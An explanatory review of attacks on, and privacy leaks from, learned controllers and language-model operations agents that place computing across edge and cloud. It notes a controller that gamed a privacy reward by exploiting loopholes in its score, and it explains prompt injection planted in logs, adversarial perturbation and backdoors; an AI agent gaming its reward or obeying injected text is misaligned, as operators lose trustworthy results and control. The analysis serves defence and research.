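# Security and privacy risks of AI agents that manage edge and cloud computing

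## How agents decide where computing runs and how they can be attacked

The edge-cloud continuum is the range of machines on which a computing task can run, from the user's own phone, camera or sensor, through small servers nearby (the edge), to distant data centres (the cloud). Nearby machines have less capacity than data centres but respond faster because data travels a shorter network path. Software agents increasingly choose where tasks run, and they must keep choosing as users move, load changes and machines fail. Vaccarella, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Adaptive Computing Across the Continuum*, describe this job as balancing performance and efficiency against user intent, security constraints and rules about where data may go. Attackers are interested in these choices because they also determine whose machine receives the user's data.

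A placement decision determines which machine runs a task, service or model query. Offloading, the most studied case, sends a task from a device to an edge or cloud server. Scheduling determines which waiting job runs next and where. Migration moves a running service to another machine, for instance when its user travels. A router sends each query to one of several language models, which may run locally or in the cloud. Control decisions change infrastructure that is already running. Scaling adds or removes servers or copies of a service, and radio allocation divides a mobile network's capacity among groups of users.

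Some mistakes in these decisions are more serious than others. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) compare decisions by how soon their effects show and how easily an operator can reverse them. A change in how requests are spread over servers shows within seconds and is easy to reverse. Moving a service is hard to undo, and its effect may take minutes or hours to appear.

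### Learned controllers

Most of these decisions still follow rules written by hand. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running services across many machines, by default adds copies of a service when a measurement such as processor use crosses a threshold. *VERA* (2026), a paper on scaling memory for scientific computing, makes the usual objections that such rules react late, must be tuned for each application, and don't account for how each allocation changes the conditions for the next.

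A learned controller replaces the rule with a policy trained from data, usually by reinforcement learning. The state *s* is what the controller reads at a given moment. The action *a* is what it chooses, and the reward *r* is a number that scores the result. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and in recent systems it is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

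maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ], with 0 < γ < 1

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. A controller trained this way may accept a slower response now to avoid a long queue later, which a threshold rule cannot do.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing Systems* (Tang and Wong, 2020) describes a system in which every phone runs its own controller to decide where its tasks run. The controller's state contains the size of the new task, the waiting times in the phone's computing and sending queues, the amount of the phone's work pending at each edge server, and a recent history of how busy each server has been. The action is to run the task locally or send it to a particular server. Instead of maximizing a reward, the controller minimizes a penalty, which is the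 task's delay, or a fixed value if the deadline passes and the system drops the task. A neural network learns to estimate the long-term penalty of each action in each state, and the phone takes the action with the lowest estimate. In simulations with 50 devices and five edge servers, this method dropped 86.4% to 95.4% fewer tasks than several existing methods. A phone cannot measure a server's load itself, so its controller relies on each server to broadcast the number of its active queues.

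Researchers have built such controllers for nearly every decision named above. *ARGOS* (2026), which proposes one, traces this research from early work on dividing servers among applications to a scheduler that its developers evaluated on a deployed Kubernetes cluster. However, Khilji and colleagues point out that operators do not use reinforcement learning for this work in production at scale.

### Operations agents

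An operations agent is a language-model agent that reads telemetry (the logs, measurements and traces that record a system's state) and uses tools to diagnose or repair infrastructure. *AgentWare* (Kasioulis, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) divides a language-model agent into four parts: a prompt template that sets its role and limits, the model, a memory, and the tools that reach sensors, databases and other services. The program combines the request, the template, the memory and a description of the tools into one text and passes it to the model. The model either answers or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, the program adds the result to the text and passes it to the model again. The parts can run on different machines, such as a tool on an edge device and the model in a data centre.

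*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop that "reads, reasons, and acts", using the example of a service that becomes too slow after a routine update. The agent looks up recent changes and who owns the service. It runs a few queries over logs and measurements to separate the likely causes, then proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. Any change should then pass policy checks and a trial on a small part of the system, with a way to reverse it automatically.

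Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a commercial agent of this kind, DevOps Agent, generally available in 2026, according to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026). According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, a ticket or a monitoring alert can start an investigation without a person asking for one, and the agent then searches measurements, logs, traces, code changes and deployment history for a cause.

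The two kinds of agent can also work together. Vaccarella and colleagues see language models as a slower upper layer that turns an operator's wishes into goals for fast learned controllers. In three of the six systems they reviewed, the language model passes execution to other agents in this way.

### Four points of exposure

An attacker can exploit either kind of agent at four points: what the agent reads, what it learned in training, what it has permission to do, and what outsiders can see of its decisions. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) gives an older list, taken from Behzadan and Munir, which names a reinforcement-learning agent's sensors, reward signals, actuators, memory and environment. That list covers tampering but omits attackers who only watch, although watching is often enough for an attack when computing systems move users' data around.

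Four kinds of attacker recur. The first is another customer, who holds an ordinary account and sends tasks to the same servers as the victim. The second is a network eavesdropper, who sees the timing, size and destination of traffic even when encryption hides the content. The third is a curious server operator, who runs the edge or cloud machine that receives the task. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) uses the standard "honest-but-curious" definition, in which this operator follows the protocol but tries to infer private information from whatever reaches the machine. The fourth is a compromised component, which is a device, server or program under the attacker's control. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) describes how malicious firmware, the low-level software built into a device, can intercept communications, alter sensor data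 or redirect a model's execution.

| Attacker | What the agent reads | What it learned in training | What it has permission to do | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer | Sends crafted inputs, extra load, or text that ends up in logs | Generates some of the load from which the controller learns | Uses the agent's permissions by steering its decisions | Sees the decisions on its own tasks |
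| Network eavesdropper | No influence, unless it also transmits | No influence, unless it also transmits | No influence | Sees where traffic goes, when, and how much |
| Curious server operator | No influence while it follows the protocol | No influence while it follows the protocol | No influence | Sees which tasks arrive and when, and their data unless encryption hides it |
| Compromised component | Reports false measurements | Supplies false rewards or corrupt model updates | Uses the agent's permissions by steering its decisions | Sees everything that passes through it |

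#### What the agent reads

Observation perturbation is a small deliberate change to the data a learned controller reads, made to change its decision. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the list of readings and L is a loss that rises as the policy moves away from its present choice. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each reading increases that loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each reading moves by at most ε in the direction that increases the loss. An attacker who wants one particular action instead defines L as the loss for that action and subtracts the step. Computing the gradient requires access to the model or to a substitute that behaves like it. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) reports that Huang and colleagues made the method work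 against deep reinforcement learning both with and without access to the model, though it was less effective when the attacker knew less.

The same idea works on agents that were not trained with reinforcement learning. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacks a confidence gate, in which a small image classifier on the device keeps its own answer when its top guess is well ahead of the runner-up and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. The classifier is a trained network, but the offloading rule is a fixed threshold. Pixel changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range, built up over 40 gradient steps, raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9% without adding requests. In a queue simulated with measured processing times and running near capacity, the attack raised the 99th-percentile delay for other users' admitted requests from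 166 ms to 1,737 ms.

*Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* argues that the more worrying attacker acts on the network itself instead of tampering with the measurements, so that true readings mislead the agent. Checking whether a reading is authentic cannot catch this attack.

The dangerous input for operations agents is text. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a language model reads, so that the model treats it as an instruction. This works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. Attackers can plant such text in logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that outsiders choose the names of stored objects, the parameters of requests and the string by which a browser identifies itself, and an accurate log copies all of these word for word. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025)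 records that Pasquini and colleagues have already misled operations agents through telemetry.

#### What the agent learned in training

An attacker who can tamper with an agent's training can plant a flaw that stays hidden until the attacker triggers it. *TrojDRL* (2019) considers two such attackers. The stronger one is inside the company that trains the agent for a client and can alter states, actions and rewards. The weaker one can alter only the states and rewards that the agent sees. Either can try to make the agent take a chosen action whenever a chosen pattern appears in its inputs.

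An attacker without inside access can still interfere by radio. In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026), a learned controller divides a base station's capacity among slices, which are virtual networks with separate service guarantees. The attacker can't reach the controller's state, which is kept inside the base station, but can jam selected transmissions so that they fail. Each failure lowers the controller's reward, so it learns from misleading results. *Trustworthy Edge AI* notes that when many edge devices train a shared model by sending in updates instead of raw data, a malicious participant can also craft updates that corrupt the model.

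Operations agents mostly use an existing general language model unchanged. Vaccarella and colleagues reviewed six systems, and none of the builders had trained the language model themselves. The risk from the model therefore lies with its supplier, where the operator can inspect very little.

#### What the agent has permission to do

An agent's permissions limit how much damage an attacker can do by misleading it. A scaling controller may have just three actions: add a copy of a service, remove one, or do nothing. Each step therefore does limited harm, however badly the controller is misled. An agent with a command line and an administrator's account has no such limit. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that whoever controls the model's decisions can use its tools without finding any flaw in the code. Their argument is hard to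 fault, but it isn't backed by measurements, because a generative model produced the initial threat list, which an expert then reviewed.

Bilal and colleagues describe an agent's authority by its read-only tools, its tools that can write, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as approvals and automatic checks. Their levels of authority range from an assistant that retrieves and summarises information to a controller that continuously submits changes and verifies the results itself. Commercial products let customers choose the level. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, a competitor to the AWS product, starts with read-only access, and customers can then widen its access and decide which actions need a person's approval. A misled agent with read-only access can still cause harm by giving a tired engineer a wrong diagnosis.

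#### What outsiders can see of its decisions

An agent's decision depends on the system's state, so anyone who sees the decision learns something about that state. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (Yang, Mushsharat and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this leak for an edge device that serves several users from one battery. Whether the device offloads a request depends partly on how much energy earlier requests have used, so a customer who sends tasks and watches where they run can infer something about other people's tasks. The paper takes this leak as its starting point and studies what must be given up to prevent it, but does not carry out the attack.

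They use differential privacy, which formally limits how much one user's data can change what others observe. The privacy parameter ε sets how strict the limit is, with smaller values meaning more privacy, and δ is a small permitted failure probability. This ε is unrelated to the one in the perturbation formula. If the system must protect each user from all the others, no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − (1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1) of the best achievable performance. At ε = 1 and δ close to zero, that is about 73%.

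Eavesdroppers can observe an offloaded task in transit, and curious operators receive it on their own machines, so neither has to infer anything from a shared budget. Over time, a device's offloading decisions can also reveal its usage pattern and location, a risk that *Entropy-Aware Task Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing* (2026) tries to reduce. In *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum*, Moghaddam, Santilli and colleagues (2026) examined 45 studies of language-model systems spread over cloud, edge and connected devices. Developers ran 29 of them on physical hardware, and many chose local designs for privacy, but only two studies measured privacy directly.

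### An invented example: the camera

Suppose a security camera in an office has to check each image for intruders. The check takes 900 ms on the camera, 120 ms on an edge server in the same building and 150 ms in the cloud, including transmission and waiting. The agent picks the fastest option, the edge server.

The 120 ms includes the waiting time that the edge server reports for its own queue. An attacker who controls that report adds 50 ms to it, without touching the images or the agent. The edge now appears to take 170 ms, longer than the cloud's 150 ms, so the agent sends the images to the cloud. Each image takes 30 ms longer than it would have at the edge, which the owner will hardly notice. But the false report also exposes private information. Pictures of the office now leave the building, the cloud operator can look at them unless something else protects them, and an eavesdropper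 along the route can tell when the camera is active.

In the gradient formula, let L be the edge delay minus the cloud delay. Raising the edge reading or lowering the cloud reading increases L, while the camera's own 900 ms does not affect it. An attacker who can alter both readings needs to change each by just over 15 ms to make the cloud look faster. With ε = 16 ms, the edge appears to take 136 ms and the cloud 134 ms. The rule is easy to see in this example, but an attacker facing a neural network has to find the gradient or probe for the point where the network's decision changes.

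In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework in Internet of Vehicles* (2021), the attacker feeds falsely low delay values to a learned agent that places services for cars on edge servers. Because the delays look acceptable, the agent mostly leaves the services where they are, while real delays grow and the load on the servers becomes uneven.

*Fooling Edge Computation Offloading via Stealthy Interference Attack* (Zhang and Xu, 2020) describes an attack on the data that a phone's learned controller uses to decide where to send its tasks. The attacker has already taken over one of five edge servers and wants the phone to send its tasks there. Weak radio interference lowers the signal quality that the controller reads, by amounts that stay within the normal range. In simulation, with 50 runs of each attack, the phone chose the compromised server 44% of the time. A one-step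 gradient method reached 37% and needed about three times the transmission power, while random interference reached 10%. The simulated attacker knew the phone's policy and the true state of the system at every step, so a less informed attacker would likely do worse.

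## Services that follow a user and reveal the user's location

Some services, such as augmented reality, respond too slowly if they run more than one network hop from the user, so the operator moves them from one edge server to the next as the user travels. An attacker who can watch these moves can track the user without altering anything that an agent reads. *Location Privacy in Mobile Edge Clouds* (He, Ciftcioglu et al., 2017) analyzes this leak and proposes a defence.

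He and colleagues, two of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, consider an eavesdropper that is either the company running the edge servers or an intruder in its systems. The eavesdropper needs to see only where each copy of a service runs and when it moves. This places the user within the coverage area of one edge site, called a cell, which can be as small as one sector of a mobile mast. An edge operator could track every user of a service from its own records, whereas tracking someone by radio requires receivers near the target. He and colleagues are particularly concerned about troops whose applications run on commercial servers.

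Their evidence comes from simulation, but a live service has leaked location in a similar way, through caching instead of migration and without relying on a learned agent. Cloudflare keeps copies of web content in data centres around the world. In January 2025, 404 Media's *Cloudflare Issue Can Leak Chat App Users' Broad Location* reported that a security researcher had built a tool to find which data centre held a copy of a given image. An attacker could send an image over Signal, Discord or X, check where the copy appeared, and learn the recipient's city or state, sometimes without the recipient clicking on anything. According to the researcher, Cloudflare has since fixed the specific issue the tool used.

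### Finding the real service among decoys

He and colleagues hide the real service among chaff services, which are copies that the user, or the service provider on the user's behalf, runs on other edge servers as decoys. The copies are identical in content, so an observer can distinguish them from the real service only by how they move. A decoy that stays still or jumps around at random is easy to rule out. One that always stays beside the real service looks convincing but still reveals the user's location.

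To judge how convincing a path is, the eavesdropper needs a model of how people move. He and colleagues use a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next cell depends only on the current one. P(y|x) is the probability of going from cell x to cell y in one time slot, and π(x) is the long-run share of time that the user spends in x, which also serves as the probability of starting there. The likelihood of a path over T slots is the product

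p(x₁, …, x_T) = π(x₁) · P(x₂|x₁) · … · P(x_T|x_{T−1})

The eavesdropper can estimate these probabilities by profiling how typical users move in the area. The maximum-likelihood detector computes p for every path it observes and picks the path with the highest value. This is a sensible rule for an eavesdropper who does not know how the user controls the decoys.

Detection accuracy is the probability that the detector picks the real service. Tracking accuracy is the average share of time slots in which the service the detector picks is in the user's cell. Tracking accuracy matters more for privacy, and it can be high even when the detector picks a decoy, because the decoy may pass through the user's cell.

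Suppose a user is equally likely to start in cell A or cell B, and stays in the same cell with probability 0.9 at each step. The user's path is AAB, with likelihood 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045. A decoy stays in A throughout, and its path AAA has likelihood 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The detector wrongly picks the decoy because its path is more likely, but still gets the user's cell right in two of the three slots.

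A decoy that stays in B would be better. Its path, BBB, also has likelihood 0.405, but it shares only the last slot with the user, so tracking accuracy falls to one third. Only BBA avoids the user completely. Its likelihood of 0.045 equals the user's, so the detector would have to guess and would be right half the time.

### Steering the decoys

The simplest strategy is to mimic the user. Each decoy moves at random with the same probabilities as the user, which leaves the detector guessing. With N services in total, one real and N − 1 decoys, the tracking accuracy is

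Σπ(x)² + (1/N) · (1 − Σπ(x)²)

The sum Σπ(x)² is the chance that two independent travellers are in the same cell. With ten equally popular cells it is 0.1, so the eavesdropper's accuracy is 55% with one decoy and 19% with nine. The accuracy never falls below 10%, however many decoys the user adds.

The optimised strategies exploit the detector's rule, and each needs only one decoy:

- **Maximum likelihood:** The decoy takes the most likely path of all. A computer can find this path in advance by treating it as a shortest-path problem in which each step costs −log P. The detector picks the decoy, but the path may cross the user's, as AAA did.
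- **Optimal offline:** Among all paths more likely than the user's, the decoy takes the one that shares the fewest slots with it. This strategy would choose BBB in the example, but it requires knowing the whole journey in advance.
- **Myopic online:** The decoy moves to its most likely next cell unless the user is there. In that case it takes the second most likely cell, provided that its path so far remains at least as likely as the user's. Otherwise it joins the user and accepts that the eavesdropper has the right cell for that slot.

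He and colleagues prove that one decoy can drive tracking accuracy to zero if the user's movement is random enough. Their proof uses a decoy that always takes the most likely step that avoids the user. In each slot, the difference between the two paths changes by

cₜ = log P(user's step) − log P(decoy's step)

The detector can pick the user only if these differences add up to zero or more. If cₜ is negative on average, the sum drifts downward, and the chance that the detector picks the user shrinks exponentially as the journey gets longer. This decoy never shares a cell with the user, so tracking accuracy shrinks too. The optimal offline strategy protects the user at least as well, and a similar condition holds for the online one. The user's next cell must be harder to predict, as measured by entropy, than the decoy's.

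The two-cell map can never meet this condition, because a decoy that avoids the user has to switch cells whenever the user does, so the two paths are always equally likely.

### Results on synthetic and taxi journeys

The synthetic tests used ten cells, 100 time slots and 1,000 runs for each setting, with one to nine decoys. The simulated users followed four movement models, from nearly random hopping to a walk that mostly drifted one way. Given enough time, the offline and online strategies could reduce tracking accuracy to zero, but the mimicking and maximum likelihood strategies never did. The eavesdropper tracked users more accurately when they moved more predictably. Extra decoys helped only the mimicking strategy.

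He and colleagues then took the recorded movements of 174 taxis over 100 minutes and divided the map into 959 cells around mobile masts. Without decoys, the detector tracked one taxi 52% of the time and four others at least 15% of the time each, compared with about 0.6% for a random guess among the 174 paths. Someone with a predictable route is therefore easy to follow even in a crowd.

For these five taxis, a single mimicking decoy did not help, while the maximum-likelihood and offline strategies lowered tracking accuracy significantly. The online strategy did relatively poorly because, 55% of the time, at least one of the five taxis had a more likely path than the decoy, so the decoy could not change the detector's choice. He and colleagues think a better planning method than their slot-by-slot rule could overcome this, but did not test one.

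### An eavesdropper who knows the strategy

All of the optimised strategies fail if the eavesdropper knows which one the user has chosen. The maximum-likelihood decoy's path depends only on the movement model, so the eavesdropper can compute it and rule it out. In the two-cell example, if AAA is known to be the decoy, AAB must be the user's path. The offline and online decoys are computed from the user's path by a fixed rule, so the eavesdropper can compute the decoy that each observed path would have produced and discard any observed path that matches one. Mimicking is unaffected because its decoys already move at random.

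He and colleagues therefore add randomisation. Before computing a decoy's path, their method picks a random time slot for each path already in the set, including the user's, and bars the new decoy from the cell that path occupies in that slot. These detours prevent the eavesdropper from predicting the decoy's path exactly. In the synthetic tests with nine decoys, the randomised strategies did about as well against an informed eavesdropper as the original strategies had against an uninformed one. On the taxi data with two decoys, the randomised maximum-likelihood and offline strategies substantially reduced tracking, but the randomised online strategy again did poorly.

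Both versions that worked on the taxi data need advance knowledge of the journey. The offline version needs the whole path, and the maximum-likelihood version needs the user's cell in at least one randomly chosen time slot. They therefore suit a planned trip better than a taxi waiting for its next fare. The test also favoured the defence somewhat, because the simulated eavesdropper discarded only paths that exactly matched a predicted decoy. An eavesdropper who also looked for paths a small detour away from a predicted decoy might do better.

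### The cost of decoys

The user pays for the edge computing capacity that each decoy uses, so one decoy roughly doubles the computing bill and nine multiply it by about ten. Decoys also use bandwidth, since each move sends a copy of the service across the network. He and colleagues acknowledge that this is expensive but do not include the cost in their strategies. They see decoys as extra protection for cases where the operator cannot secure the whole system or where being tracked would be very harmful.

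Decoys may need less bandwidth when the service is a language-model agent. *Adaptive AI Agent Placement and Migration in Edge Intelligence Systems* (2025) explains that moving such an agent requires only its memory and configuration files, not the entire code base. The decoys would still use computing resources, and an operator who can see how busy each copy is would probably notice idle ones.

### When the migration policy is learned

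The attack does not require a learned controller. *Dynamic Service Migration in Mobile Edge Computing Based on Markov Decision Process* (Wang, Urgaonkar and colleagues, 2015) uses a model of the user's movement to calculate when to move the service, without training anything. In the worst case for privacy, which He and colleagues assume, the service always follows the user. Real operators may leave a service behind when moving it costs more than serving the user from a distance, and its location then gives a rougher indication of where the user is.

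Learned controllers that move services ahead of time can also reveal where the user is going. In *FIRE* (2022), a reinforcement-learning framework for migration, the operator places the service before knowing the user's next location. *Confidence-Regulated Generative Diffusion Models for Reliable AI Agent Migration in Vehicular Metaverses* (2025) describes copying a car's AI agent to the next roadside server before the car arrives. Operators have a strong reason to move services early, because doing so can reduce delay. *User Trajectory Prediction Unifying Global and Local Temporal Information* (2025) cites a study in which migration based on predicted movement had 77.45% less delay than migration without prediction.

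A learned policy for moving a service is harder for an outsider to describe than the rule "always follow the user", but a curious operator sees every move and could train a model on them to infer the user's location.

The policy can also protect the user if its objective includes privacy. *Location-Privacy-Aware Service Migration in Mobile Edge Computing* (2020) adds the risk of a location leak to the usual costs of delay and migration. Its policy is calculated by an algorithm rather than learned. In simulations with San Francisco taxi journeys, the policy had a lower total cost than the alternatives.

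Another approach is to change identities instead of locations. *Privacy Attacks and Defenses for Digital Twin Migrations in Vehicular Metaverses* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a car and its digital replica on the roadside servers change pseudonyms at the same time. This works less well in sparse traffic, because the car has few others to be confused with.

*Cross-reality location privacy protection in 6G-enabled vehicular metaverses* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned migration policy designed for privacy. Each car has an AI agent on a roadside server or a satellite. The adversary sees the car's reported location and the server that hosts its agent, and combines them with knowledge of the car's usual routes. In each time slot, the policy chooses how far and in which direction to shift the reported location from the true one, and which server should host the agent.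 Its reward rises with the adversary's uncertainty and falls with delay and loss of service quality.

In simulations based on the journeys of five Shanghai taxis, the adversary's average uncertainty was 0.740 bits, 48.9% more than with a method that adds random noise to the location and does not learn. The car is still fairly exposed, because 0.740 bits is the uncertainty of an adversary choosing between two places when one is 79% likely. The equivalent likelihood for the simpler method is about 89%.

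Much of the gain came from the reward function, which a language model wrote and refined over several rounds while experts discarded unsuitable versions. The same kind of controller reached only 0.490 bits with a hand-written reward, about the same as the method that does not learn. The language model's reward function also rewarded the controller for placing the agent and the false location in different directions from the car.

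Luo and colleagues leave stronger adversaries to future work, but such adversaries could make a large difference. In *Revisiting Location Privacy in MEC-Enabled Computation Offloading*, Li, Ou and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker that reconstructed movement patterns with up to 91.2% accuracy against a defence that added noise to a device's offloading decisions one time slot at a time.

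## Offloading decisions that reveal what a device is doing

A server that runs tasks for a phone or sensor can learn about the device from the amount and timing of the work it receives, even if the content is encrypted. The amount indicates how much data the device is producing. The timing indicates how good the radio channel is, which depends largely on the device's distance from the server.

An agent can reveal information about a device by offloading its tasks efficiently. *Entropy-Aware Task Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing* (Ardakani, Song and Wan) simulates a device that uses 1 joule to run a task locally, 0.5 joules to send it over a good channel and 2 joules to send it over a bad one. An agent that minimises energy use will therefore send every task when the channel is good and run every task locally when it is bad, so its decisions reveal the quality of the channel.

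Suppose such a device receives zero, one, two or three new tasks at each step, with equal probability, and has a good channel half the time. If the device sends any tasks to the server, a server that knows the rule can tell exactly how many new tasks there were and that the channel is good. If it sends none, the server's best guess is that the channel is bad and there were no new tasks. Overall, the server is right about the channel 87.5% of the time and about the number of tasks 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% and 25% for blind guesses.

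A device's usage pattern is the record of how much data it produces over time. Ardakani and colleagues describe how an attacker could use this pattern as a fingerprint to locate a target. The attacker compares the traffic at a compromised server with the target's recorded usage pattern. A match indicates that the target is near that server.

To exploit the shared-battery leak that Yang and colleagues analyse, another customer could submit tasks when the target usually does. The capacity that customer receives would then suggest whether the target's jobs are heavy or light.

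### Privacy terms in the reward

A learned controller is trained to maximise its reward, so an obvious defence is to add privacy to that reward. *Privacy-Preserved Task Offloading in Mobile Blockchain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Pathirana and colleagues, 2019) does this for phones that process data from health sensors. The phones also earn money by mining, or competing to add records to a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. The attacker is a curious edge server.

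At each step the controller reads five quantities: the new data D₁, the stored data D₀, the channel quality g, the mining power the phone has bought and the price it paid. Its action x is 1 if it sends the data to the server and 0 if it processes the data locally. The reward is

r = P + R − C

where R is the income from mining, C is a weighted sum of delay and energy, and P is a privacy score with two parts:

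- **Usage pattern:** |D₀ − x(D₀ + D₁)| when the channel is good, and 0 when it is bad.
- **Location:** 1 when the phone sends data over a bad channel, and 0 otherwise. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets how much this part counts.

The usage-pattern formula is meant to make the phone sometimes hold data back when the channel is good and sometimes send data when it is bad, but as printed it does not do this. If the phone has 60 kB of new data and nothing stored, sending all of it over a good channel scores 60 and keeping it scores 0, so the formula rewards the behaviour that leaks information. Replacing the first D₀ with D₁ reverses the two scores and fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation, so the error may be only in the notation.

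In simulations with ten phones and equal weights on delay and energy, the controller averaged 55.8 ms of delay and 6.9 W of power. Sending everything averaged 94.6 ms and 14.3 W, while sending nothing averaged 75.4 ms and 9.1 W. The controller's privacy score was about 5% higher than that of an earlier learned method and about 13% higher than that of a method based on constrained optimisation.

Nguyen and colleagues did not train the same controller without the privacy score, so their results do not show how much protecting privacy reduces performance. They also tested a real phone with an Amazon edge service, but only to compare local and remote processing. Sending a 150 kB file to the service took 43% less time and used 19% less energy than processing it on the phone.

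The privacy score rose with the amount of data under every method, as expected of a score that counts kilobytes. The rise does not mean that a phone producing more data is harder to profile. Nguyen and colleagues did not simulate a server trying to infer anything.

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2023) also take this two-part approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Task Offloading in Integrated Satellite-Terrestrial Networks*. They reward an agent for protecting usage-pattern and location privacy when a device on the ground sends tasks to passing satellites.

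### Rewarding unpredictability

A device can earn a high score of this kind and still reveal the state of its channel. For example, a device could reverse the energy-saving rule, running everything locally when the channel is good and sending everything when it is bad. It would earn the full location score whenever it has data to send, and with the corrected formula it would also score well on usage patterns. But a server that knows the reversed rule could still infer the channel 87.5% of the time, the same as before, so the device would use more energy without hiding its channel any better.

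Ardakani and colleagues replace the score with entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. Their privacy term is the joint entropy of the number of new tasks (D), the channel state (G) and the number of tasks sent (T).

P = H(D, G, T) = −Σ p(d, g, t) · log₂ p(d, g, t)

The term is largest when every combination of the three is equally common. The controller estimates the probabilities from the last 128 or 160 steps. Since the reward now depends on past behaviour, the controller uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. It can also split its tasks between sending, local processing and storage, whereas the phones in the 2019 study could only send everything or nothing.

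They simulated one device and one server, and compared their controller with two others. One ignores privacy, and they trained the other on a 2017 score that was later developed into the one Nguyen and colleagues use.

| Controller | Delay per task | Energy per task | H(D, T) | H(G, T) | 2017 privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores privacy | 0.112 s | 0.748 J | 2.623 bits | 1.818 bits | 0.004 |
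| Trained on the 2017 score | 0.104 s | 1.169 J | 2.405 bits | 1.373 bits | 7.489 |
| Trained on entropy (128 steps) | 0.411 s | 1.539 J | 4.481 bits | 3.335 bits | 3.713 |

The controller trained on the 2017 score did extremely well on it, but its behaviour was more predictable than that of the controller that ignored privacy, and it used 56% more energy per task. Ardakani and colleagues conclude that it had found loopholes in the score, and the reversed rule above is one way this can happen.

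The entropy controller was much less predictable, but it doubled the energy per task and more than tripled the delay. Users can reduce energy use by giving privacy less weight. Lowering the weight from 20 to 2 cut energy from 2.04 to 0.94 J per task, but it also reduced the entropy H(D, T) from 4.73 to 3.65 bits.

Entropy is a better target than the older score, but a device can also raise joint entropy without hiding any more from the server. Suppose a device has zero to three new tasks (D), all equally likely, and tosses a coin to decide whether to send that many tasks or four more from its store. If T is the number sent, H(D, T) is 3 bits, compared with 2 bits if the device simply sends its new tasks. The extra bit comes from the coin toss, and the server can still work out D exactly by subtracting four from any number above three.

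Privacy depends on the conditional entropy H(D|T), the uncertainty about D that remains once the server has seen T. Ardakani and colleagues' inequalities show only that the best attacker's success rate is at least 2 to the power −H(D|T). They don't prove, as Ardakani and colleagues claim, that raising the entropy makes a correct guess less likely. Raising it lowers this bound, but the success rate may be well above the bound. For the simple energy-saving rule, H(D|T) is about 1.2 bits, so the bound is 43%, while the server's actual success rate is 62.5%.

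### Personal privacy requirements

A method published in November 2026 adjusts privacy to the user and the task. Rafid, Famitafreshi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Privacy-Aware MARL Offloading in the Edge-Cloud Continuum*, give each device its own learned controller, which divides every task between the device, an edge server and the cloud. The devices train with shared information but decide separately. Each task has a privacy requirement:

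w₁ · sensitivity + w₂ · user preference − w₃ · urgency

Sensitivity depends on how long and how often the task uses sensitive data. Urgency lowers the privacy requirement, so an urgent medical reading receives a lower score than the same reading when it isn't urgent. That may be reasonable in an emergency, but it would also give patients' data the least protection when they are most ill.

The controller must satisfy constraints on privacy, delay and energy. If it satisfies all three for a whole training episode, its reward is the inverse of its average cost. If it violates any of them, it receives a penalty instead. In simulations with 10 to 45 devices, the method had lower costs and used less energy than two other multi-agent methods, and it completed over 90% of tasks on time.

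These results do not show whether the method protects anyone's privacy. Rafid and colleagues give no formula for a privacy violation and report no measure of privacy. Their success rate is based only on whether tasks met their deadlines.

### Scores and measured attacks

Some researchers calculate an attacker's chance of success without simulating an attacker. *Threat Aware Task Offloading and Caching for Secure UAV Assisted Vehicular Consumer Electronics* (2026) sets the leakage L to the amount of data sent times a constant η, and the probability of a successful inference to 1 − e^(−βL), where β is another constant. If two cars send the same total amount of data, this formula gives the same probability for both, even if one sends the same amount at every step and the other's traffic rises and falls with its distance from the server. An attacker would learn far more from the second car's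 traffic.

A more convincing test would train an attacker on a record of the device's decisions and compare its accuracy with blind guessing and with an attack on a controller that ignores privacy. Li and colleagues ran such a test for location. Nobody has run one for the reward-based methods above, so their privacy results show only that the controllers learned to raise the scores their designers chose.

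### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a limit that holds whatever method the attacker uses. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two adjacent inputs r and r′ and any set of outputs X,

Pr[M(r) ∈ X] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(r′) ∈ X] + δ

No output can then be much more likely under one of two adjacent inputs than under the other, so an observer who sees the output learns little about which input produced it. The designer's choice of which inputs count as adjacent determines what the guarantee protects.

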